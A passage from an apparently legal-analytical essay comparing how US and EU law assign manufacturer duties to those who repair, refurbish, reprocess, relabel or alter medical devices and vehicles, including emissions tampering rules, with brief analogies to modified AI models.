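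The existing rules probably already cover the work described in some of the most alarming stories. In one account submitted to FDA, which the agency did not verify, an X-ray film developer caught fire after a servicer bypassed its thermal fuse. If the account is true, the bypass was probably remanufacturing, which would mean the servicer already had a manufacturer's duties. Better enforcement would address such a case more directly than new duties for everyone who replaces a worn part.

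FDA declined to require either reporting or registration. It doubted that more reports would help when existing ones were so incomplete, and it thought registration alone would not show whether servicing was safe. The second argument is weaker, because a register would at least have given FDA the number of firms, which it had to estimate, and would have helped inspectors find servicers whose work had become remanufacturing. FDA preferred that manufacturers, hospitals and independent firms work together voluntarily to collect data on repairs and errors. The 2024 guidance clarified the definitions but left this policy unchanged, and Morgan Lewis' *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024) describes the guidance as unlikely to satisfy the critics.

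### Remanufacturing by accident

Whether work on a device is servicing or remanufacturing depends on the device's original specifications, but the repairer may not have them. Some specifications are missing from the instructions, and standard test equipment can't measure all of them. A repairer who wants only to restore a device may therefore change it significantly without knowing it, which FDA calls unintentional remanufacturing.

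One of FDA's examples shows how a careful repairer might work without all of the manufacturer's specifications. An infusion pump has a bent door that pinches the tube and makes the flow inaccurate. The repairer buys a compatible but stiffer door from another company, without knowing what the original was made of. The repairer measures the door, hinges and latch, checks that the door closes as before and confirms that the flow is accurate again. FDA accepts this as a repair. The method works because the accuracy range is known and the repairer can measure the flow. It would fail for a specification the manufacturer had kept secret, such as the number of cleaning cycles a seal must withstand.

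FDA's answer is to encourage manufacturers to publish what servicers need. Its recommended list for the labelling of reusable devices includes:

- the main performance and safety specifications
- critical dimensions and electrical characteristics
- a maintenance schedule, with tests and the results a device must achieve to pass
- explanations of error codes and alarms
- warnings for people who service the device
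- the software's version number and release date

FDA also said in its announcement of the guidance, quoted by Infection Control Today (2024), that its rules should not be seen as an obstacle to giving independent servicers information and tools. But the list is only a recommendation. Krueger said at the webinar that FDA was "not requiring specific labeling information" and was not forcing companies to disclose trade secrets. A manufacturer that earns money from repairs has a commercial reason to publish as little as possible, and it faces no penalty under this guidance for doing so. If a repairer then makes a mistake that the manufacturer could have prevented by publishing more, the repairer bears the legal risk.

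By the end of 2017, lawmakers in several states had proposed making disclosure compulsory. Bills in Illinois and New Jersey would have required manufacturers to give independent repairers the same diagnostic tools or documents that they gave their own repair networks. These bills did not mention medical devices but might have covered them, according to FDA. A New York bill excluded devices covered by federal law, and one in Massachusetts excluded class III devices.

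Federal law already requires manufacturers of diagnostic X-ray systems to give anyone who asks the information needed to assemble, install, adjust and test the equipment so that it meets federal performance standards. Manufacturers may charge no more than the cost of publishing and distributing this information. Endoscope repairers have no equivalent right and must rely on manufacturers to share such information voluntarily.

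## Refurbished, relabelled and reprocessed medical devices

In the United States, a repairer who restores a device to its original specifications and use does not take on a manufacturer's duties, but in the EU a repairer can become the manufacturer even if the device works exactly as it did when new. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (European Parliament and Council, 2017), the Medical Device Regulation, sets the EU rules and has applied since 26 May 2021. It covers full refurbishment, relabelling, changes of purpose and other modifications, and the reuse of single-use devices.

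### A new lifetime for an old device

Under Article 2(30), a person who fully refurbishes a device and markets it under their own name or trademark is its manufacturer. Article 2(31) defines full refurbishing as completely rebuilding a used device, or making a new device from used ones, so that it conforms to the regulation, and assigning it a new lifetime.

Suppose a hospital retires an ultrasound scanner after the ten years its maker planned for, and a firm strips it down, replaces the worn parts and sells it under its own name for another seven years of use. The firm would become the scanner's manufacturer. A workshop that only replaced a cracked probe would not, because the scanner would keep its original lifetime. FDA would probably treat both jobs as servicing if the scanner still met its original specifications.

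FDA compares a device with the version its maker lawfully sold, but an EU refurbisher must meet the current regulation, even if the device first went on sale under older, less demanding rules. The refurbisher needs a clinical evaluation (an assessment of the evidence that the device is safe and works in patients), a quality system and access to an expert in regulatory compliance. It must keep the technical documents for at least ten years after it sells the last such device, or 15 years for implants.

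It must also have enough financial cover for its potential liability, in proportion to its size and the device's risk. This reduces the general problem that a small workshop may modify a product and take on a manufacturer's liability without being able to pay for an injury.

### Names, purposes and modifications

Article 16 makes an importer, a distributor or anyone else the manufacturer of a device in three situations, the first of which is selling it under their own name. Importers and distributors can avoid this by agreeing with the original manufacturer that its name will be on the label and it will remain responsible.

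Anyone who changes a device's intended purpose also becomes its manufacturer, even without doing any physical work on it. For example, a dealer becomes the manufacturer of a scanner by advertising it for examining unborn babies when the original manufacturer had assessed it only for examining muscles.

The remaining trigger is modifying a device in such a way that compliance "may be affected". The Commission's 2021 draft of the machinery regulation used almost the same words, but lawmakers replaced them with a much narrower test. The medical device rules keep the broad wording and apply it to everyone. The modification doesn't have to create a hazard, and it doesn't matter whether the original manufacturer foresaw it. This suits products that doctors use on people who can't judge the risk themselves, but it gives repairers little help in deciding which replacement parts they can fit without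 becoming the manufacturer.

Article 16 exempts people who assemble or adapt a device for an individual patient without changing its intended purpose. A technician can reshape a wheelchair seat to fit one patient without becoming the wheelchair's manufacturer. The exemption would not cover selling the reshaped seat as a standard product.

Hospitals have a separate exemption, under Article 5(5), for devices they make and use themselves. Such a device must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements, and the hospital must:

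- keep the device within its own legal entity
- work under a suitable quality system
- justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs
- document the design and production, and publish a declaration with its name and address
- review clinical experience and correct any problems

The exemption excludes production on an industrial scale. Authorities can inspect the hospital and ask it to justify how it made, modified and used the device. Hobbyists who alter their own machines have no comparable duties; the hospital does because the patient, rather than the modifier, bears the risk.

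### German labels on blood-sugar tests

The Court of Justice considered the limits of relabelling in a dispute between the wholesaler Servoprax and Roche's German diagnostics company. Servoprax imported blood-glucose tests into Germany and gave them German labels and instructions (EU Law Radar, *Case C-277/15, Servoprax*). The manufacturer had already completed the conformity assessment. Servoprax was a parallel importer, meaning that it bought genuine products in one member state and sold them in another outside the manufacturer's distribution network. Bird & Bird's *Parallel importation of In Vitro diagnostic medical devices* describes the issue as whether such an importer needed a supplementary CE marking.

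On 13 October 2016, the Court ruled that translating the label and instructions did not require a new assessment under an older directive on diagnostic tests. Article 16 of both the Medical Device Regulation and Regulation 2017/746 on diagnostic tests now expressly states a similar rule.

A mistake in translating the instructions can still hurt someone. Suppose the original instructions tell patients to eat something if their blood sugar falls below 4 millimoles per litre, which is about 72 milligrams per decilitre. If the importer changes the unit to milligrams per decilitre but leaves the number at 4, a patient could ignore a dangerously low reading from a working test strip.

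Article 16 deals with this risk without making the translator a manufacturer. Importers and distributors must have a quality system that keeps translations accurate and up to date, and must state on the device, its packaging or an accompanying document who did the work. They must notify the original manufacturer and the national authority at least 28 days before selling the relabelled product. They must also send the authority a certificate from a notified body confirming that their quality system complies.

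Variations on the Servoprax case show how the rule works:

| What the importer does | Does it become the manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| Translates the label and instructions | No |
| Changes the size of the outer box, because the national market requires it | No, if this cannot affect the original condition of the product |
| Breaks the seal on sterile lancets to make smaller packs | Probably, because the regulation presumes that this harms the product |
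| Sells the test under its own brand | Yes, unless an agreement keeps the original manufacturer responsible and names it on the label |
| Advertises a test meant for people with diabetes as a way to diagnose the disease | Yes, because it has changed the intended purpose |

### Overriding a single-use label

A single-use device, such as a catheter threaded into the heart to measure its electrical signals, is one that its maker intends for one person during a single procedure. Reprocessing means cleaning, disinfecting or sterilising a used device, testing it and restoring its function to make it safe to reuse.

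Under Article 17, anyone who reprocesses a single-use device for further use in the EU is normally its manufacturer. There is no exception for small changes, so a firm that restores a catheter exactly to its original condition still becomes its manufacturer. The original maker's assessment covered use on the first patient only, and the reprocessor has to show that the catheter is safe for the next one.

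The regulation also makes the reprocessor a producer under product liability law. The reprocessor's name replaces the original maker's on the label, so a hospital with a faulty catheter knows which firm to contact. The instructions must still mention the original maker.

Reprocessing is legal only where national law permits it. Member states that permit it may restrict it further, and may set lighter rules for hospitals that reprocess devices for their own use. These hospitals must meet most of the conditions for in-house devices, but don't have to show that no equivalent device is on the market. That condition would make little sense here, since the original device is on the market.

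Hospitals under this regime must make the reprocessed device as safe and effective as the original, and follow common specifications that the Commission adopted in 2020. The specifications cover the whole process, from cleaning to final testing and incident reporting. They also require the hospital to reverse engineer the device to identify its construction and materials, because the hospital has no access to the maker's design file. A notified body must certify that the hospital complies. Member states may extend the regime to outside firms that reprocess a hospital's devices and return them to the same hospital.

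The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) found that 10 of the 30 countries it covered allowed reprocessing:

| National rule | Countries |
|---|---|
| Full manufacturer's duties only | Ireland, Netherlands, Poland |
| Lighter hospital regime only | Croatia, Sweden |
| Both routes | Belgium, Germany, Iceland, Portugal, Spain |
| Reprocessing not permitted | The other 20, including France and Italy |

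Most of the ten add their own restrictions. Some ban the reprocessing of implants, or of devices that have touched brain or spinal tissue. Others forbid sending used devices abroad for reprocessing.

### A route that few have taken

When the study behind the European Commission's report ended in December 2023, only six of 38 notified bodies offered to certify reprocessed devices or the reprocessing itself, and none had issued a certificate. The study identified fewer than ten firms that reprocessed devices as manufacturers, only two of them active in the EU.

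Nine of the 19 hospitals that answered the survey reprocessed or reused single-use devices, or planned to. None had a certificate or had applied for one. Any hospital already working under the lighter regime needed a certificate, so the figures suggest that some reprocessing broke the rules. However, the sample was small and not random, and some of the nine may only have been planning to reprocess or reuse devices.

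The hospital regime is therefore not much lighter in practice. Five notified bodies told the researchers that they certified reprocessing under the common specifications, but the Association of Medical Device Reprocessors, a trade group, wrote in its *Position Paper Article 17* (March 2025) that no notified body did so. Both statements may be true if the five offered certification but had never completed one. Notified bodies told the researchers that they were busy moving older certificates to the new regulation, and they had little reason to build expertise in reprocessing because there were few potential customers.

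### The American route

The United States adopted the same basic rule earlier and did not leave the choice to individual states. In August 2000, the FDA announced that it would hold hospitals and outside firms that reprocessed single-use devices to the same requirements as the original manufacturers.

The Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act of 2002 requires reprocessors of devices that FDA selects to submit validation data on cleaning, sterilisation and performance. The data must show that the device still passes the 510(k) test of substantial equivalence after the maximum number of times the firm plans to reprocess it. A firm that plans to reprocess a catheter five times must therefore show that it still passes after the fifth cycle, not just the first. This prevents gradual wear from taking the device below the standard that FDA accepted.

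In 2008, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that the available information did not indicate a higher health risk from reprocessed devices than from new ones, but that the data did not allow a rigorous comparison. The finding suggests there were no large, obvious dangers, but it can't rule out a small increase in infections or failures.

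Newer European evidence is mostly opinion. In the European Commission's study, all 30 national authorities named possible health risks as a challenge, and 25 named cost savings as an opportunity. Sixteen authorities and 18 notified bodies complained of a lack of evidence. One hospital thought that reprocessed heart catheters might work better in patients with difficult anatomy because they can be less stiff, but this also means that they no longer behave like the originals.

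### Why the duties could move

Reprocessors can realistically carry a manufacturer's duties because there are few enough of them for a regulator to inspect each one. By contrast, FDA estimated that more than 16,000 firms serviced medical devices.

A reprocessor also treats the same catheter model thousands of times by the same method, so one validation study covers every unit. It can test each catheter before releasing it and discard any that fail. Its customers are hospitals with addresses and purchasing records, so it can recall a faulty batch.

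The price of a reprocessed device has to cover the cost of compliance, and the cost per device depends on volume. If a validation study costs €400,000, a firm that reprocesses 20,000 catheters pays €20 for each. A hospital that does the same study for 200 catheters pays €2,000 for each, which is probably more than it could save. This may help explain why 10 of the 19 hospitals in the EU survey did not want to reprocess devices. The main reasons they gave were a lack of skills and resources, concerns about patient safety and a lack of interest.

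The European results show that a reprocessor needs a country that permits the work and a notified body willing to certify it, as well as a suitable business model. The original maker may also change a catheter's material or shape without telling anyone, and the reprocessor's validation would then apply to a design that no longer exists. The common specifications require procedures to detect such changes, but a change of plastic may not be visible.

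### The proposed revision

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the regulation that would change both articles. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, importers and distributors that translate or repackage would no longer need a certificate from a notified body or have to give 28 days' notice. They would still need a quality system, but no outsider would routinely check it before sale.

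A less conspicuous proposed change would affect everyone who modifies devices, because Article 16 would apply only to a person who "places a product on the market or puts it into service". A workshop that alters a hospital's own scanner and returns it might avoid the manufacturer's duties, because the scanner was already on the market and in service. But the article would still refer to modifying devices "already placed on the market", which suggests that lawmakers don't intend to exempt every later change. Unless they clarify the wording, the courts may have to decide which changes are exempt.

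The revision would also give hospitals more freedom with in-house devices. They could transfer a device to another hospital when public health or patient safety justified it. If an equivalent product came onto the market, they could keep making and using their own for up to ten years after learning of it.

Article 17 would change most under the proposal. A manufacturer can now label a device single-use without meeting any set criteria, and one industry association told the Commission's researchers that manufacturers have a strong economic incentive to do so. The proposal would allow the label only if the device's design, materials or other properties prevented the manufacturer from ensuring safe reuse, which it would have to justify in its technical documents. The manufacturer would have to provide reprocessing instructions for every other device, and hospitals that followed them would not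 become manufacturers.

Outside firms could still fully refurbish single-use devices, and would then be their manufacturers. Member states would lose their power to ban the practice. AMDR supports these changes in *Major Reforms to EU Medical Device Regulations*, but wants the law to preserve the rules for firms that reprocess a hospital's devices as a service. The proposal does not clearly preserve those rules, because the devices never return to the market.

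*Single-use by design* (2026), published on 9 September by the original makers' trade association, MedTech Europe, argues that reusability should not be the default. Both associations have a commercial interest, since each reprocessed catheter may replace the sale of a new one. The case for making reusability the default is that the maker has the design file and can assess reuse more cheaply than a reprocessor working backwards from a used device. But a maker that profits from selling replacements also has a reason to conclude that reuse is unsafe, so the rule depends on how closely notified bodies and authorities check the maker's justification.

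The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which negotiations with the Council can begin. Both institutions must adopt a revision before Articles 16 and 17 can change, and under the Commission's text the new Article 17 would apply only five years after the revision enters into force. If it enters into force in 2027, makers could keep using the single-use label without justifying it until 2032.

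## Certifying altered and multi-stage vehicles

Under medical-device law, one firm is usually responsible for the whole device, but vehicle law must also cover products that several firms build in turn. An ambulance, for example, may start as a bare chassis from a large carmaker and pass through two or three other businesses before a hospital buys it.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, while in the EU a national authority must first approve each type of vehicle. The table shows how one van moves through the American and German systems, listing the responsible party and then the document.

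| Step | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| A carmaker builds the chassis | Carmaker; handover document for the next firm | Carmaker; type approval and certificate of conformity for the incomplete vehicle |
| A second firm lengthens the frame | That firm, for its changes; addendum to the handover document | That firm, for its changes; approval and certificate for its stage |
| A specialist finishes the ambulance | Specialist; certification label | Specialist, for its own stage; final approval and new certificate |
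| A dealer fits a winch before the first sale | Dealer; second label | Dealer, if the van may no longer comply; new approval |
| A later owner changes the suspension | Nobody certifies the result, but a workshop may not knowingly disable safety equipment | Owner; papers for the part, an inspection report or a new operating permit |

### The handover document

Under the US definitions (reproduced in FindLaw, 2025), an incomplete vehicle has at least a chassis, power train, steering, suspension and brakes but needs more work before it can perform its intended function. Its maker must supply an "incomplete vehicle document" for the next firm that works on it. Navistar's *Incomplete Vehicle Document* (2021), for a truck chassis, states on its front page that the document must stay with the vehicle until someone certifies the vehicle as complete.

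Part 568 of the federal vehicle rules, in eCFR's *Vehicles Manufactured in Two or More Stages* (2005), prescribes the contents. The document identifies the chassis, gives the maximum weight for the finished vehicle and for each axle, and lists the types of vehicle that a builder may make from it. For every safety standard that could apply, it then contains one of three statements:

- The finished vehicle will meet the standard if nobody alters certain parts, such as the windscreen wipers.
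- The finished vehicle will meet the standard under specific conditions. In the sample statement for air brakes, the builder must respect the axle weight limits, keep the centre of gravity no higher than nine feet (2.7 metres) and leave the brake parts alone.
- The chassis maker makes no promise, because compliance depends on parts that the chassis doesn't have yet.

The chassis maker certifies that these statements are accurate and that later firms can rely on them. A builder that stays within the conditions can therefore base its own certification on the chassis maker's work, a practice the industry calls pass-through certification.

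Suppose the van's chassis weighs 2,500 kg, its centre of gravity is 0.7 metres above the ground, and the document's limit for the finished vehicle's centre of gravity is 1.2 metres. The ambulance builder adds a 2,000 kg patient compartment with its centre of gravity at 1.6 metres. The combined centre of gravity is (2,500 × 0.7 + 2,000 × 1.6) ÷ 4,500 = 1.1 metres, so the builder can rely on the brake statement. If the builder also mounts 300 kg of equipment on the roof, at 2.8 metres, the centre of gravity rises to (4,950 + 840) ÷ 4,800, or about 1.21 metres, and the builder can no longer rely on the statement.

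The ambulance may still brake well enough, but the builder now has to establish that itself. The builder can still rely on the other statements, because under the United States Code's *Certification of compliance*, a later manufacturer certifies for each standard separately either that it followed the document or that it has taken responsibility for compliance.

### Who answers for which stage

The firm that lengthens the frame is an intermediate manufacturer. It must pass on the handover document, and if its work makes any statement in the document wrong, it must add a signed-off correction with its name and address. Without that correction, the ambulance builder would rely on statements that describe the van before it was lengthened.

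The ambulance builder is the final-stage manufacturer, which completes the vehicle and certifies it. It may apply the standards in force on any day from when the chassis maker finished its work to when the ambulance is complete, so a new standard doesn't make a chassis already in the builder's yard useless. A chassis maker or intermediate manufacturer can also assume legal responsibility for the finished vehicle, which relieves later manufacturers of their duties under Part 568.

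Organizations that complete vehicles for their own use must still certify them. NTEA's *Who is Exempt From Vehicle Safety Certification?* (2026), a guide from the work-truck industry's trade association, warns that fleets often assume they are exempt. For example, a city ambulance service that buys a new chassis and fits the body in its own workshop is a final-stage manufacturer.

In a final rule in the Federal Register (2005), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, used the example of a school bus whose seats fail a safety test to show how responsibility is divided. If the final builder lost the special fasteners and used bolts from a hardware shop instead, the issue is whether it followed the handover document. If it fitted the seats correctly but the maker of the bus shell left out the reinforcing plates under the floor, that maker is responsible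 for the invalid certification.

Recalls follow a simpler rule. In 2005 the final-stage manufacturer was ultimately responsible for them, although chassis makers nearly always ran the recalls for their own faults. NHTSA had proposed settling disputes by assigning the recall to whichever firm was best placed to run it. Chassis makers objected, partly because they expected the agency to choose the richest firm, and NHTSA dropped the idea. With one default party, disputes between firms don't delay a recall, but a small body builder may have to organise one for a fault it didn't cause.

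### How much should the chassis maker promise?

Until September 2006, pass-through certification was available only for a chassis with a finished cab. Builders who started with any other chassis had to certify the whole vehicle themselves, and most could not crash-test it or do the engineering analysis that might replace a test. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that a standard on steering columns was impracticable for these builders. Fifteen years later, NHTSA responded by extending pass-through certification to all incomplete vehicles. It also gave later-stage firms an extra year to meet most new standards and let them apply for temporary exemptions from crash-test requirements.

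The truck makers International and Freightliner argued that a chassis maker can't foresee everything a later firm might do and shouldn't be responsible for it. NTEA told NHTSA that chassis makers' handover documents were often so restrictive that builders couldn't use them, and it wanted chassis makers to be required to write them in good faith. NHTSA refused because it thought such a duty was too subjective to enforce. It added that chassis makers already had a business reason to write workable documents, since customers wouldn't buy a chassis that couldn't be made into a lawful vehicle.

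That argument has limits, because a chassis maker reduces its own legal risk with every condition it adds, while the builder pays for the extra testing. Competition corrects this only if the builder can switch to another chassis. An AI developer writing a similar document for a model would have the same reason to promise little.

### Changes before the first sale

Once the ambulance builder has certified the van, anyone who changes it before its first sale to a user is an "alterer". Someone who only paints it or fits parts that attach easily, such as mirrors and wheels, is not. A dealer who replaces a new pickup's cargo box with a flatbed can be an alterer, and so, according to NTEA, can one who installs a winch or snowplough.

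Section 567.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Requirements for persons who alter certified vehicles* (2005), requires the alterer to determine that the vehicle still meets the standards. The alterer must leave the original label in place and add a second one with the alterer's name, the month and year of the work, and a statement that the vehicle conforms to all the standards the alteration affected. If the weight ratings or vehicle type have changed, the second label must include the new ratings or type.

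An alterer is responsible only for its own work. In 1977, a lawyer asked NHTSA whether an alterer was responsible for the entire vehicle. Levin (1977), in *FMVSR Interpretation*, replied for the agency that it would not hold an alterer liable for faults that were the original manufacturer's responsibility and unaffected by the alteration. By contrast, someone who substantially modifies a standalone machine in the EU is probably responsible for all of it.

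### After the first sale

The duty to certify ends when the vehicle reaches its first user. NTEA puts the cut-off after someone has certified the vehicle as complete and a state has licensed and titled it. From then on, the main federal limit is section 30122, *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (United States Code, 2023), which Congress first enacted in 1974. It applies to manufacturers, distributors, dealers, repair businesses and, since a 2015 amendment, rental companies. These businesses may not knowingly "make inoperative" any device or design feature installed to meet a safety standard. They may disable one during a repair if they reasonably believe that nobody will use the vehicle in the meantime, except for testing.

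Vehicle owners are not on the list, so section 30122 doesn't apply if a private buyer of the retired ambulance raises its suspension himself, though state law may restrict what he can drive on the road. If he pays a workshop to do it, the workshop breaks the law if it knows that the new springs will stop a required stability-control system from working. Nobody has to recertify the vehicle or add a label in either case.

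The rule is also narrower than a general duty to keep vehicles safe. If higher springs made the van easier to tip over but didn't disable anything that a standard requires, the workshop would not have breached section 30122.

NHTSA can seek fines from a business that breaks the rule, but it said in 2005 that it couldn't make the business recall vehicles with defects its work caused. It also knew of alterers who had waited until the customer took possession to make changes that put the vehicle out of compliance. A dealer that fits a winch to a van before delivery has to certify the altered van, but if it fits the winch after delivery, it only has to avoid knowingly disabling safety equipment.

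The difficulties of body builders suggest why the law doesn't make every later customiser a manufacturer, though NHTSA's 2005 rule doesn't address the question directly. If most body builders couldn't carry out crash tests or equivalent engineering analysis, an ordinary garage working on a customer's only van is even less likely to manage it. Section 30122 requires much less of the garage, which needs to understand only the safety equipment its work affects.

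Cost is only a partial justification, however. Alterers already certify only their own changes, and Congress could extend that limited duty to firms that do major conversions on used vehicles. This would remove the incentive to delay conversions until after delivery and would not affect ordinary repairs.

### Approval in stages in Europe

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which has applied since 1 September 2020, uses type approval. An authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the requirements, and the manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds to that type. In multi-stage approval, one or more authorities approve the incomplete vehicle type and then the vehicle type at each later stage. This procedure also covers a complete vehicle that another manufacturer converts.

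Each manufacturer is responsible for the parts it adds or modifies. Under Annex IX of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, a later manufacturer isn't responsible for parts that an authority approved at an earlier stage, unless it modifies them so much that the earlier approval becomes invalid. It has further duties if it changes the vehicle's category. If the carmaker had the van approved as a goods vehicle, the ambulance builder must also meet the requirements for passenger vehicles, the category that includes ambulances.

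The regulation gives builders a stronger right to information than the American rules do. Before granting approval, the authority must ensure that the firms have suitable arrangements for exchanging documents. A chassis maker that changes its design must tell the next firm about anything that may affect an approval, no later than when it starts building the changed chassis. In the United States, NHTSA found that chassis makers often supplied the information builders needed only shortly before a new standard took effect, and sometimes afterwards.

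Before approving the final stage, the authority checks the documents for every requirement, including those that an earlier approval covers. The new certificate repeats the earlier stage's approval number, so an inspector can trace the ambulance back to its chassis. However, removable racks and linings for a cargo area need no new approval if they affect the existing one only by adding weight and meet one further condition.

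A dealer or importer becomes the manufacturer if it modifies a vehicle so that the vehicle "may no longer comply". This threshold is low, as it is for machinery, and whoever meets it needs an authority's approval as well as its own assessment. National authorities must later test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, with a minimum of five tests a year, so a country that registers a million vehicles a year has to test only 25. A specialist that converts a few dozen ambulances a year may never have one tested.

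### When a change ends the operating permit

German law extends the approval system to changes that owners make years later. A vehicle needs an operating permit (*Betriebserlaubnis*). Maibach's *Fahrzeugzulassungsrecht kompakt* explains that registration offices treat both EU and national approvals as this permit. Under section 19 of the vehicle licensing regulation (StVZO), the permit ends if a change turns the vehicle into a different kind of vehicle, is likely to endanger road users, or worsens its exhaust emissions or noise.

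This happens without an official decision. According to the German parliament's research service (Bundestag, 2018), the owner may then drive the vehicle only for an expert inspection. If the vehicle still meets the rules, the authority issues a new permit.

An owner can keep the permit by using a part whose approval covers the vehicle and following the approval's conditions. The owner needs to have other parts inspected promptly after fitting them. The buyer of the retired ambulance could choose springs whose papers cover his model, have an inspector check the work and keep the report in the van. If he fits springs without any papers and they are likely to endanger others, he loses the permit as soon as he fits them.

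The order of these steps mattered for a BMW owner near Munich. In September 2025, police at a routine traffic check noticed that he had replaced the bonnet and boot lid with sportier-looking ones and had no proof of approval. The district office gave him 14 days to take the car off the road, apply for a new permit or report that he had sold or given away the car, and threatened a €500 penalty. He took the car off the road. Two weeks later, he obtained an inspection report and argued that the car was lawful again.

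In *Erlöschen der Betriebserlaubnis, Anordnung der Außerbetriebsetzung eines Kfz* (2026), VG München refused to suspend the order to take his car off the road while his case continued. It held that a mere possibility of danger does not end a permit, and that authorities must find a degree of probability in each case. Here it thought the bonnet might come off at speed. The later inspection could not revive the old permit, so he had to submit the report with an application for a new one. But the court added that keeping the car off the road would seem disproportionate if it now met the technical requirements.

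He received the order as the vehicle's registered keeper and did not become its manufacturer. He had no duty to assemble a technical file for the whole BMW or to organise recalls, because under the German system an expert examines each altered car and the owner does not have to certify it. This is practical because each car has a number plate and a registered keeper, and police can stop it on the road and compare it with its papers.

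## Emissions tampering and defeat devices

In Germany, the owner of an altered car can have it inspected and apply for a new permit, whereas US law on vehicle emissions prohibits certain alterations by default. Section 203(a)(3)(A) of the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, prohibits tampering, which means removing a vehicle's emissions controls or making them inoperative. Section 203(a)(3)(B) prohibits making, selling, offering for sale or installing a defeat device, a part or program with "a principal effect" of bypassing or disabling those controls. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces both.

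Neither part makes a tuner the manufacturer of the vehicle. A workshop that removes the particulate filter from a diesel pickup breaks the law and can be fined, but it doesn't take over the truck maker's certificate, warranties or recalls. The main exception is someone who rebuilds used components into a vehicle or engine that counts as new. An EPA certificate must generally cover such a product before anyone sells it or puts it back into service, according to *EPA Tampering Policy* (Bodine, 2020), a memorandum by the agency's head of enforcement at the time.

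### Who the bans cover

Congress extended the tampering ban in steps, as notes in the United States Code show. In 1970 it prohibited manufacturers and dealers from knowingly disabling emissions controls after a vehicle's sale. In 1977 it added repair businesses and companies that operate fleets. Since 1990 the ban has covered "any person", including an owner working on his own truck. Federal safety law still doesn't stop such owners from disabling required safety equipment. The laws may differ because a missing safety device mainly endangers people in or near the vehicle, while exhaust can harm people far away.

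Part (B), which also took its present form in 1990, covers suppliers who know, or should know, that customers will use a part to defeat the controls. Disabling the controls needs to be only one of the part's principal effects, so a program that adds 50 horsepower by switching off the exhaust treatment is still a defeat device.

Part (B) also makes enforcement easier. One company may supply defeat devices for tens of thousands of trucks, and EPA can stop it with a single case, whereas finding each altered truck would take a great many inspections. The agency therefore concentrates on companies that make or sell defeat devices, companies that tamper with commercial fleets, and workshops that routinely remove emissions equipment.

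The Act allows ordinary repairs. A mechanic may disconnect an emissions control to repair or replace it, or temporarily while repairing something else, as long as the control works properly afterwards. The Act doesn't require mechanics to use the original manufacturer's parts. It also allows conversions to clean alternative fuels under certain conditions.

In 2020 the maximum civil penalty for tampering was $48,192 per act for manufacturers and dealers and $4,819 per act for individuals. The maximum for defeat devices was $4,819 per device. These amounts rise periodically with inflation.

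### A documented reasonable basis

Many harmless parts connect to systems that affect emissions, such as the air intake or the exhaust. If EPA pursued every change to these systems, few independent firms could safely sell parts. Its policy since 1974 has therefore been to normally take no action against people who have a documented "reasonable basis" to conclude that their work doesn't worsen emissions. The 2020 memorandum replaced the original policy but kept this principle. The memorandum isn't binding, and EPA can depart from it in individual cases.

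Bodine gives six examples of a reasonable basis:

- The work restores the part to the configuration that EPA certified.
- A replacement exhaust-treatment system for an older vehicle passes emissions tests covering at least half of the vehicle's regulatory useful life.
- Someone adds an exhaust-treatment system to a vehicle that never had one, and an expert would expect emissions to fall.
- Emissions tests show that the altered vehicle will meet all the standards for its full useful life.
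- EPA has certified the part.
- The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, has exempted the part from California's own tampering ban.

The documents must exist by the time of the sale or the work, so testing a part only after an EPA inspector calls is normally too late.

EPA compares a repaired emissions control with its certified configuration, not with its condition when the vehicle came in for repair. FDA judges medical-device repairs in much the same way. If a truck arrives with its filter already missing, the mechanic can avoid liability for tampering by restoring the filter or declining to work on that system.

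The policy excludes the onboard diagnostic system, the sensors and software that monitor the emissions controls and turn on the "check engine" light. EPA may act against a change to this system even if emissions stay the same. This is stricter than the rest of the policy because a driver or inspector who relies on the light can't tell that a control has failed if someone has disabled the warning.

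### One engine tune, four routes

Suppose a small firm writes a tune for a turbocharged petrol car. A tune is a software file that changes the settings in the engine's computer, much as an adapter changes an AI model. The firm's tune adds power by changing the fuel supply and ignition timing. It does not alter the catalytic converter or the diagnostics.

The tune may still be a defeat device, because carmakers use fuel timing as an emissions control. In EPA's tests, a tune could triple a vehicle's emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, even with the filters and catalysts in place. Since the tune changes the certified configuration, the firm can't call it a repair. The firm has four ways to show that the tune is acceptable.

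The firm can do its own emissions testing. It must choose the "worst case" among the cars it sells the tune for, install the tune and run essentially the same tests the carmaker had to run for certification. The car must behave the same on the road as it does in the test. The firm may then market the tune only for cars that the test car represents.

The altered car's emissions can rise as long as they stay within the legal limit. Suppose the limit is 100 milligrams per mile, and the car emits 60 before the tune and 80 afterwards. If wear adds 20% over the car's useful life, its emissions reach 96 and it passes. If the car emitted 85 after the tune, its emissions would reach 102 and it would fail. EPA doesn't approve such tests in advance, so the firm learns whether the agency accepts its evidence only if there is an investigation.

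A second route is California's exemption procedure. *Freedom to Fix* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that replacement parts identical in function to the originals need no approval there. The tune needs approval because it modifies the car. The tuning company must show through tests or engineering analysis that the car will still meet its certified standards and that its diagnostics will still work. If CARB agrees, it issues an Executive Order. The company can then sell the tune in California, and EPA will normally accept the order as a reasonable basis under federal law.

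Third, EPA runs its own voluntary certification programme for light-duty vehicle and truck parts. The certificate protects the firm only while the part stays as certified. If a dealer later adjusts the tune for one customer's car, the firm can't rely on the certificate for that version.

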